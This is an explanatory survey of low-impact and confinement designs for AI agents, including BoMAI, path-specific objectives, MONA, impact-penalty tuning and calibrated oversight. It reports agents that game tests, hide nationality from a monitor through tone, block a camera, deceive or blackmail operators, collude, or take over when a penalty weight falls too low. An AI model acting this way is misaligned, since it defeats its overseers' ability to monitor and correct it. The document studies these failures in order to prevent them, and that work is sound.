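Very low probabilities can also disrupt training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes tests with a reference policy whose average action achieved 60% of the best possible performance. As the researchers made this policy more certain of its actions, the KL penalty and the size of the training updates exploded, and the agents learned less or stopped learning. An imitator therefore has to rule out enough to avoid leaving the agent a loophole, but not so much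 that the agent can't learn. The pessimistic imitator could ask for help instead, but it would need help most often in unfamiliar situations, where its human helpers may not know what to do either.

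## Confining the agent's goal to a region, a route or a period

Designers can also try to narrow the goal itself. If the agent's score depends only on what happens in one room, through one causal route or within one hour, they might hope that the agent will leave everything else alone.

### Why a small goal has a large reach

Suppose an agent scores 1 if a certain tray holds 100 paperclips at six o'clock, and 0 otherwise. If it uses only the wire in the room, it succeeds 99% of the time. In the other 1%, the power fails, the wire runs out or someone moves the tray. If the agent seized the local power station, took all the wire in town and locked everyone out of the building, it might succeed 99.9% of the time. Its expected score would rise from 0.99 to 0.999, with no penalty for any of these actions.

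The boundary limits which results count towards the score, but the agent can still use anything that affects those results. Computing power is the most general example. An agent whose goal covers a single room could plan better with more computers, so it has a reason to turn the rest of the planet into computers and send their answers back to the room.

A repair suggested in 2012 for this case adds a rule that the agent must not trust any computation run outside its region. A distant data centre would then seem worthless to the agent.

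The rule has a gap even for computers, because many problems are hard to solve but easy to check. If outside computers find the two prime factors of a 600-digit number, the agent can multiply them inside its region to confirm the answer. It then benefits from an outside computation without having to trust it. To close the gap, designers would have to forbid the agent to use anything that an outside computation helped to produce. That might include the wire, the electricity and the operator's typed instructions.

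The rule also doesn't restrict other uses of the outside world. The agent can draw power from a power station or keep people out with a locked gate without trusting any computation.

The agent also has no reason to prevent accidents outside its region. Suppose it builds tiny self-copying machines because they bend wire well. It would stop them from multiplying out of control in its own region, where a swarm could ruin the tray, but it would gain nothing by stopping them elsewhere. Both the goal and the rule also depend on the agent's world model putting the boundary where the designers intended.

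### A universe in two halves

Turner, who led the work on attainable utility preservation, described an imaginary world in which confinement would work in the blog post *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes*. People live in the left half of a universe and an AI runs in the right half. The people magically send the AI a utility function once, and after that nothing in either half can affect the other. For simplicity, each side's utility is the sum of a score for each half:

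*u*(whole history) = *u*(left half) + *u*(right half).

Suppose the AI expects the left half to contribute 40 points. One plan for the right half would earn 10 points and another would earn 7, so the totals are 50 and 47. The left half adds the same amount to both, so it can't change which plan the AI prefers. Even if the AI's goal is badly wrong, it has no reason to kill the people in the left half or to seek power over them. It may still gather resources in the right half.

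Even though the AI's utility function in this example covers the whole universe, the people are safe because the AI can't affect them and they can't help or hinder it. By contrast, the paperclip agent's score leaves out the power station, but the power station affects the tray. To confine an agent, designers have to remove every causal path that runs from its actions, through the rest of the world, to its score.

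Turner's argument assumes that the AI judges its options by what they cause. Under some other decision theories, it might commit to making people's lives worse unless events in the left half served its goal. It could also simulate people on its own computers and torture them.

Commenters questioned how much the example helps. One pointed out that the people would have to write down their values correctly in a single message, because any information that came back would give the AI a way to affect them. Another argued that if people care about what happens in the right half, they still lose something if the AI there is badly directed. A useful system has to release an answer, but designers could have it release the answer only when doing so can no longer affect the agent's score.

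### A sealed room with a door that ends the episode

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent on this principle. They called it BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. An episode runs as follows:

1. A human operator sits in a room with the computer, and the only door locks. No information can leave while the door is shut.
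2. At each step, the agent prints some text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to leave early, the agent receives 0 for every remaining step, and only then does the door open.
4. The operator leaves and can use what the agent wrote. The next episode starts when an operator returns and begins it.

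The agent chooses its text to maximise reward in the current episode only. Suppose an episode has 20 steps and the agent expects a reward of 0.8 at each. If it uses step 5 to persuade the operator to go out and seize a steelworks, the episode ends when the operator leaves, and the agent loses the remaining 15 rewards, a total of 12. The steelworks can't make up the loss because the episode is over before anyone reaches it. Armstrong's sealed box, by contrast, only hides whether the AI is running.

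Cohen and colleagues call an agent "unambitious" if it has nothing to gain from influencing the outside world. They want a human operator to judge work such as a research proposal, though an automatic system could assign rewards for simple tasks. They don't count the operator as a safety measure.

### The human explorer

The agent has to learn how its environment works, which normally involves trying unfamiliar actions. Some of these could be disastrous, so BoMAI leaves exploration to a second person, called the mentor. In an exploratory episode, the mentor chooses all the actions and the agent learns from what happens.

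The agent keeps a set of possible world models and a set of possible descriptions of the mentor's behaviour, each with a probability. Before each episode, it calculates how much it expects to learn if the mentor takes over. It multiplies this by a constant to get the probability of calling the mentor, capped at 1.

The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the squares of the exploration probabilities have a finite expected sum, which means the agent calls the mentor less and less. They also prove that in the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, but present this as speculation.

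Both proofs assume that the true world model and the true description of the mentor are among the agent's hypotheses. To guarantee this, the agent would have to consider something like every world a computer could simulate. No real computer could do that, so BoMAI is a theoretical design.

### The safety theorem

Even an accurate world model might leave the agent with a reason to influence the outside world. The computer stores each reward in its memory, and someone could alter the memory after the door opens. If nobody has ever done so, the agent's experience fits equally well with a world model in which the reward is the number the operator types and one in which it is the number that ends up in the computer's memory. An agent that used the memory-based model might trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later change the stored number.

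Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising world models that need a lot of memory during an episode. Each world model is a program limited to ℓ cells of working memory while it predicts an episode, but with unlimited memory between episodes. Its starting probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1.

A program that predicts what the operator will type can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends. Predicting the later contents of the computer's memory should take more cells, because the program must work out what will happen outside before it can give the reward. Ten extra cells would make its starting probability about 1,000 times lower if β is 0.5, and ten billion times lower if β is 0.1.

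A world model is "benign" if the rewards it predicts don't depend on any outside events that result from the agent's actions in that episode. The theorem states that, as β approaches 0,

*P*(from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a benign model) → 1.

Designers can therefore make this probability as close to 1 as they like by choosing a small enough β.

The proof also assumes that every highly accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true model. This is plausible, since a model of a room and the world around it should need more memory than a model of the room alone. But a model might also fail to be benign while using little extra memory, by including one crude rule about the outside world instead of simulating it.

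Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence that larger environments need more memory, using ten simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that performed above the median. In the three simplest tasks, whose states consist of two to four numbers, the widest layers had between 8 and 24 units. In the two most complex, whose states consist of 24 numbers, they had 400 and 1,600. The researchers call this preliminary evidence, and they still wanted to compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, which is the case the assumption covers.

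The theorem also puts no limit on how many episodes the agent needs before it becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument about the early period. They expect the agent to learn quickly that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A very small β might prolong this period, because it also lowers the starting probability of the true model.

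### The operator is not protected

The theorem concerns the world outside the room. Inside the room, the operator is the agent's only source of reward, so the agent gains from anything that makes the operator type a higher number.

The agent therefore has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Suppose an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the agent answers "yes", the operator leaves and the agent loses its remaining rewards, so it does better to answer "no". Over a long episode, a very capable agent might also manipulate the operator into always giving it the maximum reward.

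Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent may deceive its operator, but they don't think this would be catastrophic. When people discover that an answer was wrong, they can return better informed and ask for the best argument against the agent's next proposal. The 2021 paper also suggests having two agents argue for opposite answers in the room, with both losing if the door opens early. Each would then have a reason to expose the other's false arguments.

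The researchers take blackmail more seriously. The agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it full marks. It would have no reason to cancel the threat after getting them, since it gains nothing from protecting the outside world. The researchers answer that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. This answer is good if the operator stays calm and knows which actions would carry out the threat, but weaker if the agent can get the operator to help unknowingly.

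An operator might also leave the room with a harmful idea and spread it. The agent has no incentive to cause or prevent that spread.

### Removing a causal route

Designers can sometimes remove an agent's incentive without putting it in a sealed room. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to find an agent's incentives from a diagram of causes and effects, in which arrows connect the agent's decision, its utility and other variables. The agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to its utility.

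For example, a system that recommends articles might earn a point for every click. The diagram contains two routes from its choice of article to its reward:

- choice of article → clicks
- choice of article → reader's tastes → clicks

The system can earn clicks by finding articles that suit the reader or by making the reader's tastes more predictable. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed rewarding it only for effects that don't pass through the reader's tastes. They call parts of the environment such as a person's tastes "delicate", because they are easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what they should be.

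For each action, designers estimate what the delicate part would have been after some default action, and calculate the reward as if it were still like that. The agent maximises

*U*(*a*, *Z*ₐ₀),

where *a* is the action it is considering, *a*₀ is the default action and *Z*ₐ₀ is the delicate part of the environment as it would be after *a*₀. Nothing the agent does can change *Z*ₐ₀, so it has no reason to try.

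Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is so slow that it earns the agent only 1 point. The short path would earn 10 points, but a person is blocking it beside a river, and the agent can push the person into the river.

| Plan | Ordinary reward | Reward calculated as if the person had not moved |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 |
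| Try the short path | 0 | 0 |
| Push the person in, then take the short path | 10 | 0 |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path. But if the person happens to fall in, the calculation starts from their new position and the agent takes the short path. When the agent acted at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

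Choosing a default action raises the same difficulties as choosing a baseline for an impact penalty. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or freezing that part at its current value. Beyond a single step, experiments can't generally isolate the effects that travel along one route, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

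### No incentive to affect something is different from no effect on it

A path-specific objective only stops the agent from using part of the environment as a means to an end. It can't prevent damage that is of no use to the agent, such as the vase that the box-fetching robot broke. An impact penalty can count this damage whatever the agent's reason for causing it.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add the condition that the delicate part must be stable, meaning that it is unlikely to be harmed unless an agent has an incentive to influence it. A vase is not stable in this sense. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions.

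The method was tested in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. Across 100 runs, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics, which strengthens their interest even if the system has no incentive to do so. Recommending articles at random also caused some drift.

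### Rewarding one step at a time

BoMAI limits the agent's goal to one episode. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shortens the period to a single step and does not use BoMAI's sealed room. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, where "myopic" means short-sighted.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. In MONA, it gets credit only for

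immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step helps. Using a causal diagram, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. It may therefore try to impress the overseer now, but has no incentive to set up a trick that will pay off at a later step.

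MONA is a method designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Three experiments each compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. The only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In a programming task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very simple tests, which a bad program could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. The researchers ran each method ten times. They had prompted the model to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement,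 and they think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

In another task, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers invented data in which nationality always predicted the correct decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion.

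The monitor caught almost none of this, and the average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both methods. When the researchers changed only the nationalities on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. The MONA agent's decisions were about as good as they could be without knowing the nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the ordinary agent for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

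The remaining experiment used a gridworld called Camera Dropbox. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent is meant to deliver only one. However, the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. If the intended route took 10 steps, it would earn 0.9 points, while blocking the camera and delivering both boxes in 30 steps would earn 1.7. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't.

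The approval in the gridworld came from a policy that already behaved correctly, so the researchers were assuming an excellent overseer. When they added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some planning horizon gave good performance without the trick.

A fourth experiment, in which agents could collude in auctions, was inconclusive because the ordinary agents never learned to collude reliably.

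### What the overseer may look at

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, the researchers tried calculating approval automatically, based on the result when a frozen copy of the model made the decision. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because this helped the frozen copy reach the profitable decision. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that approval should depend on whether an action looks sensible, not on how it turns out.

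Asking better forecasters can cause a similar problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the gridworld experiment and, using the PPO algorithm, confirmed the published difference between ordinary training and MONA. It also introduced several ways to learn the approval signal, to begin testing how the choice of method affects safety and performance. The reproduction is evidence for the gridworld result, but not for the two results with language models.

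### The cost in performance

MONA almost always earns less measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't optimise total reward. In the programming task, the lower reward was an improvement, since the extra reward came from bad tests. But when the reward is accurate, earning less of it means performing worse. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because an overseer wouldn't see its value in advance.

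However, the overseer's limits don't restrict the agent to human performance. If the approval for each action equals the future reward an expert would earn after it, MONA does at least as well as the expert. If the approval equals the future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

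MONA also doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step. In the programming task, an agent could write a program that just lists the expected answers to the tests. Designers can reduce this risk by making each step small enough for the overseer to judge, but a short step can still do a lot of damage, for example by starting a program that runs for a week.

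## Getting useful work out of a limited agent

An agent can satisfy any impact limit by doing nothing. Under the formula *U* = *u* − μ*R*, doing nothing scores 0 whatever the penalty weight μ, so the agent stays idle if every useful plan scores below 0. Armstrong admitted in *Reduced impact AI* that his undetectability test, on its own, was a very complicated way of making an AI do nothing.

Useful work also tends to attract attention. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that visible evidence of an AI's work may by itself affect economic policy, philosophy and how people build later AIs. In Armstrong's example, people ask an AI where to aim a giant laser on the moon to stop a comet. A correct answer saves the planet, which any reasonable measure of impact would count as an enormous change.

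### Choosing the penalty weight

Suppose an agent has three plans. It can stay idle, do its task in public view, or take over the world to make sure the task gets done.

| Plan | *u* | *R* | Score at μ = 0.002 | Score at μ = 0.001 | Score at μ = 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do the task in view | 0.9 | 900 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Take over | 1 | 1,000 | −1 | 0 | 0.1 |

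When μ is above 0.001, the agent stays idle. At exactly 0.001 all three plans tie, and at any lower value the takeover scores highest. No value of μ makes the task the single best plan, because the task and the takeover yield the same amount of *u* per unit of impact.

Now suppose the agent can do the task with an *R* of only 1. It prefers the task to doing nothing as long as μ is below 0.9. It prefers the task to the takeover as long as μ is above about 0.0001, because the takeover's extra 0.1 points of *u* are then worth less than the penalty for its extra 999 units of impact. The designers can choose any weight between these limits, and the upper limit is about 9,000 times the lower one.

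Real designers wouldn't know these numbers. They could start with a very large μ and lower it until the agent did something, but Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. The designers might lower μ a million times while the agent stayed idle, then skip past the safe range with the next step. An idle agent behaves the same way at every setting, so they couldn't tell beforehand that the next step was too large.

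Lindner and colleagues add that any fixed step size can skip the safe range. If the task has an *R* of 800, that range runs from 0.0005 to about 0.0011. Designers who start at 0.02 and divide by ten each time will try 0.002, which leaves the agent idle, and then 0.0002, which lets it take over.

A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* thought that if the agent expects the designers to lower μ whenever it refuses to work, it might keep refusing until the penalty hardly matters. Armstrong replied that designers could prevent this with the barriers he had proposed to stop AIs that never communicate from bargaining with each other.

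The agent may not gain by holding out anyway. With *R* = 1 and μ = 0.5, doing the task now scores 0.4. If the agent's refusal leads to a takeover by a later version, and the agent counts that takeover as its own impact at the current weight, refusing scores 1 − 500 = −499. The agent gains by refusing only if its measure of impact leaves out what the designers do in response.

A hard cap on impact can succeed where a weight fails. In the table, a rule against any plan with an *R* above 950 would make the task the best permitted plan. But the designers would have to place the cap between 900 and 1,000 without knowing either number. They would also have to apply it to every possible outcome, because a cap on the average would let the agent toss a coin to choose between the task and the takeover. The coin toss has an average *R* of 950, which is within the cap, and a higher *u* than the task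 alone.

Neither a weight nor a cap can correct a poor measure of impact. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction produces a tonne of toxic waste and another produces three tonnes of harmless oxygen for the same output, then at every positive μ the AI either shuts down the plant or chooses the toxic reaction. Lindner and colleagues suggest that designers could instead have the agent stop and ask for feedback when *R* is high. People could then approve the laser shot, provided they could judge the plan.

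### Giving the agent privacy

If publicity deters the agent from useful work, designers can give it some privacy. Armstrong's box does this by hiding whether the AI is running. He imagines a steady stream of paperclips passing through the AI's room while people keep sloppy records of the number. If the AI adds a few, nobody will be able to tell 50 years later, so it will have done a little useful work with an impact close to zero.

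A commenter asked why this approach was better than ordinary boxing, in which designers physically restrict what an AI can affect. Armstrong conceded that it was not yet much different from a really well-boxed AI. Another commenter answered that greater intelligence helps an AI escape from a box, but also helps it keep its impact low if it wants to. A sealed computer can still affect the world through sound and electromagnetic waves, which a box may fail to block but an impact penalty would cover.

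Privacy helps only with work that nobody needs to notice. It doesn't help with the comet, since people will certainly notice whether it hits. It also leaves people exposed to any harm too small or too brief for the impact measure to detect.

### An exempt output channel

For the comet, Armstrong relies on the exempt output channel, for example a particular wire that carries the AI's message. Armstrong and Levinstein write the penalty for this version as

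*R* = max |*P*(*V* | *X*, *O*) − *P*(*V* | ¬*X*, *O*)|,

where *O* is the message and *V* is a set of values for the variables that define the cells. The formula compares two worlds that both contain the message. If the AI sends the right coordinates, people fire the laser and survive in both worlds, so their survival adds nothing to *R*. If the AI also leaves its room and builds factories, the factories exist only in the world where it ran, and *R* rises.

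The comparison requires a world in which the AI never ran but the message arrived anyway. Armstrong therefore connects the output wire to a noisy gas if the start signal fails. Random fluctuations in the gas could produce any message. The chance of a particular 100-byte message is only about one in 10²⁴¹, but the formula only requires a probability above zero.

Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher, noticed that this method can fail if the AI could start by accident. Suppose a stray cosmic ray has one chance in 10³⁰ of starting it. If the start signal failed but a sensible message still arrived, the cosmic ray would be a far better explanation than the gas. The comparison world would then probably contain a running AI, so a takeover might not count as a difference. Armstrong fixes this by specifying that the gas produced the message in the comparison world.

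A commenter worried that the AI might still look for a reason behind such an unlikely accident. It might decide that aliens had controlled the gas, or that it was in a simulation containing only its immediate surroundings, in which case it might see no harm in destroying the rest of the world. The commenter suggested splitting the problem into questions with one-bit answers, since the gas would produce each correct bit by chance half the time. But someone else had warned that AIs working on separate parts of a problem could collude, so that their short answers combined into one long message.

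The exemption leaves the message unrestricted. Suppose the message contains the code for an unrestricted paperclip maximiser, and people run it. In the comparison world, the gas types the same code and people run it too. Both worlds end up full of paperclips, so *R* is close to zero.

Designers can reduce this danger by keeping the channel narrow. An AI that can send only two coordinates has little room to send a program. It might still choose coordinates that knock part of the comet onto a city, or hide a second message in the timing of the signal. One commenter also argued that some questions have no safe range of answers, perhaps including how to build the laser within 12 months. Armstrong agreed that the channel is dangerous. He claimed only that it would be the one unsafe part of the system, so designers could concentrate their other precautions there. He also considered applying a reduced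 penalty to effects that pass through it.

### Conditioning on success

Armstrong and Levinstein propose replacing the gas with something that can write sensible messages, such as a chatbot, a simulated human brain or a person sworn to silence. A coherent message would then be unsurprising even if the AI never ran. But without an exemption for the message, the AI would keep its impact low by imitating the chatbot perfectly, and so would be no more useful than the chatbot.

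The designers can avoid this problem by exempting the AI's success from the penalty instead of its message. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random draw makes the recommendation if the AI is off. A year later, if the recommended stock has outperformed all the others, the designers make an announcement, *A*, that the advice was good. Without the AI, *A* has a probability of 1/1,000. The penalty compares the world given *X* and *A* with the world given ¬*X* and *A*.

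If the AI picks the best stock 60% of the time, it makes the announcement 600 times as likely. This increase doesn't count towards *R*, because both worlds in the comparison already contain a winning recommendation. The AI can therefore give advice as good as the luckiest guess. If it rigged the market or seized the winning company, the result would differ from an ordinary lucky win, and *R* should rise.

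An announcement of success would be a bad goal for an AI, because the AI could fake it. Armstrong and Levinstein use the announcement only to identify successful worlds in which the AI never ran, so nobody in them has a superhuman ability to fake it. Using an announcement also means the designers don't have to define wealth or good advice precisely.

The penalty applies only to futures in which the announcement comes. In the other 40%, it doesn't limit what the AI does. The AI might behave well until its stock started to lose money, then do something drastic to recover the loss.

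The method also works only for successes that could plausibly happen by luck. A one-in-1,000 stock pick is unusual, but the world in which it happens is otherwise ordinary. If a random message had a one-in-a-trillion chance of describing a cure for cancer, a world where it did might be strange in other ways, and an AI that stayed close to that world might not be safe. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want the announcement to have a reasonable probability without the AI.

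### Two agents with half the answer each

Several low-impact AIs can have a large impact together. Armstrong and Levinstein list this as a known problem with their approach, but they also use the combined effect to aim the laser.

In one thought experiment, two AIs, Alice and Bob, are switched on by separate chance events *X* and *Y*. Alice's goal is to output the correct horizontal coordinate, and Bob's is to output the correct vertical one. Each AI's impact penalty counts only the worlds in which the other is off.

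In a world without Bob, nobody has the vertical coordinate, so the laser misses no matter what Alice does. She can therefore output the correct horizontal coordinate with almost no impact there. Bob can do the same for the vertical coordinate. If each start signal fails one time in a million, both AIs run 99.9998% of the time, and the laser then hits its target.

If Alice escaped or hid a dangerous program in her output, this would usually matter even without Bob, so her penalty would cover it. The penalties don't cover effects that need both coordinates. Suppose a crewed space station lies in the laser's path. With only one correct coordinate, the beam misses the station as well as the comet, so neither AI receives a penalty for destroying it. The AIs therefore have no reason either to aim at the station or to avoid it.

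The arrangement also requires that the AIs never meet. If Alice and Bob were robots, Alice might see Bob moving around even though she has to act as if he were off. She would need an elaborate explanation for what she saw, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect her behaviour to become undefined.

They considered having each AI learn general rules, such as "don't take over the world", from the cases where the other AI is off, and then build a subagent that follows those rules everywhere. But the rule "do nothing if Bob is off, and start a nuclear war if he is on" also has a low impact whenever Bob is off. People find this rule absurdly artificial, but nobody has an easy formal way to separate artificial rules from natural ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty with "grue", an invented colour word that means green for things examined before a certain date and blue for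 all others.

### Adjusting the weight from experience

Designers could also let the penalty weight change while the agent works. The May 2026 paper *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* does this with a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO).

At each step, the agent proposes several actions, including a safe baseline such as deferring to a human, and scores how useful each one is. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, then score every action. An action's penalty is the total difference between its overseer scores and the baseline's, much as in attainable utility preservation (AUP). The agent takes the action with the highest value of usefulness minus μ times the penalty.

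Afterwards, someone reports a loss ℓ between 0 for a harmless action and 1 for a bad one. The weight then changes by the rule

new μ = old μ + η(ℓ − α),

where α is the rate of bad actions the designers will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.3, a bad action raises μ by 0.27 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.03. Nine harmless actions cancel one bad one, so the weight holds steady when one action in ten is bad.

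The paper proves that the average loss over the first *n* actions is at most

α + ((μ* − μ₀)/η + 1)/*n*,

where μ₀ is the starting weight and μ* is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline action. Once μ reaches μ*, the agent causes no losses and the weight falls, so μ can never go far above μ*. This limits how often bad actions can exceed the target. If μ* is 3, μ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the agent can take at most 11 bad actions more than the target allows, however long it runs.

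This guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, including one chosen by an adversary. It requires a baseline action that never causes a loss, and overseers who score every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline. Someone also has to observe and report the losses. Random errors in the reports average out over time and delays matter less and less, but consistent errors don't go away. If the agent can hide all its harm, every reported loss is 0 and the weight keeps falling.

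The worse the overseers are at distinguishing harmful actions from the baseline, the more cautious the agent has to be. If the agent never rates an action more than 1 point above the baseline, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least 0.5, a penalty weight of 2 prevents all harm. If the smallest penalty for a harmful action is only 0.001, because the overseers can barely distinguish it from the baseline, the weight may need to reach 1,000. At that weight, the agent would also reject most harmless actions.

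### How well the calibration worked

The main test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real programming issues. For each issue, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions, or patches, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The agent scored patches by effort, so it favoured the one that might contain the flaw. The least thorough patch was the baseline. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged each patch after seeing only four random files from the project.

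| Setting | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO, target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method controlled the rate of flawed patches well, but with a 5% target it let through 15 of them while solving only seven more issues than the baseline. Medium-effort patches never contained a planted flaw, so a rule banning the most thorough patch would have let no flawed patches through.

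CCO adapted much better than a method in which the overseers voted on each patch and the acceptance threshold changed over time. When the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80%, the voting method let through flawed patches at a rate of 18.2%, against a target of 5%, while CCO's rate was 6.1%.

Another test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games with moral choices. In one game, the unrestricted agent committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a 15% target, the rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was about the same, at 55.5. With a 5% target, the rate fell to 6.2% and the reward to 39.5. In another game, a 10% target reduced the violation rate from 30.0% to 8.2% and the reward by about a quarter.

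One experiment compared CCO with fixed-weight AUP in a gridworld where an agent could harm animals, which were common in summer and scarce in winter. At nearly the same rate of harmful steps, about 22.5%, the CCO agent earned 70 points and the AUP agent 62. In one winter comparison, the AUP agent waited for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 cells, while the CCO agent visited 36. The CCO agent also did more harm that winter, because CCO restricted it less when the danger seemed lower.

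The rule suits frequent, recoverable mistakes, but is much less suitable for the choice between the task and a takeover. Even if the task has an *R* of only 1 and the weight μ starts well inside the safe range, every harmless action lowers μ a little, until it falls below 0.0001 and the agent takes over. The rule would then raise μ, but by that time nobody could enforce it. The paper acknowledges that controlling a long-run rate protects poorly against very rare catastrophes.

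### Ranking low impact above the task

Designers can avoid weighing impact against the task by making low impact a strict priority. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this as part of a design for corrigibility, which means that an AI accepts correction and shutdown. The agent has five separate scores, in this order of priority:

1. waiting for human approval before acting
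2. keeping the off-switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. having a low impact
5. doing the task

The impact score is a version of AUP for agents that can't observe everything. It averages how much an action changes the expected value of each auxiliary goal, given the agent's beliefs. Suppose the two auxiliary goals are a working off-switch and a working power supply. If an action leaves the off-switch certain to work but lowers the chance of a working power supply from 99% to 89%, the penalty is 0.05.

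The agent adds up the five scores using weights far enough apart that a lower priority can't outweigh a higher one. If the task score runs from −1 to 1 and the smallest penalty for an impact is 0.05, low impact must have more than 40 times the weight of the task, so that even the smallest weighted penalty is larger than the most the agent could gain from the task.

This amounts to choosing a very large μ, which makes the agent idle again. If the agent can propose doing nothing, it will prefer that to any useful action with a measurable impact. Human approval doesn't solve this, because people can't approve a proposal that the agent never makes. The agent is useful only if its task doesn't affect the auxiliary goals. If those goals involve only the off-switch and the power supply, a robot could fetch boxes without penalty, but it could also break vases without penalty.

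Nayebi proves that the agent obeys its priorities exactly in a game with one round, and that small errors in the learned scores lead to a proportionally small chance of failure. He also suggests ways to build the scores into language models. Developers would score impact by measuring distances between a model's internal representations. He considers this workable for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but expects agents that use tools for hours to need richer training data.

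The theorem for games with many rounds has a very restrictive condition, which is that the safety margin for each priority must exceed 2*B*γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and *B* here is the largest total score available in one round. The margin for low impact is smaller than the weight on low impact. Three other priorities have larger weights, so this weight is less than a quarter of *B*. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent values a reward two rounds away at less than 1/81 of an immediate one. Spacing the weights further apart doesn't help, because this increases *B* too.

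The bound on failure also weakens quickly as the game gets longer. When γ is 0.1, the bound multiplies the agent's errors by at least 11,111 over five rounds and by more than a billion over ten.

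## What the agent's world model must get right

An agent with an impact penalty avoids the changes it predicts, so an error in its world model can leave the penalty small while the actual change is large. Naiff and Goel consider this problem as important as choosing a baseline or a measure of change, but in 2023 they found very little written about it.

### Finding the wire

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty, *R*, compares the future given the switch-on event *X* with the future given ¬*X*. The agent's world model therefore has to represent one particular signal in one particular wire. Suppose the computer also writes "started" in a log file, and a fault leaves the entry out one time in a million. If the agent's model takes *X* to be the log entry, the agent runs in both worlds it compares. A takeover would happen in both, so *R* would be close to zero.

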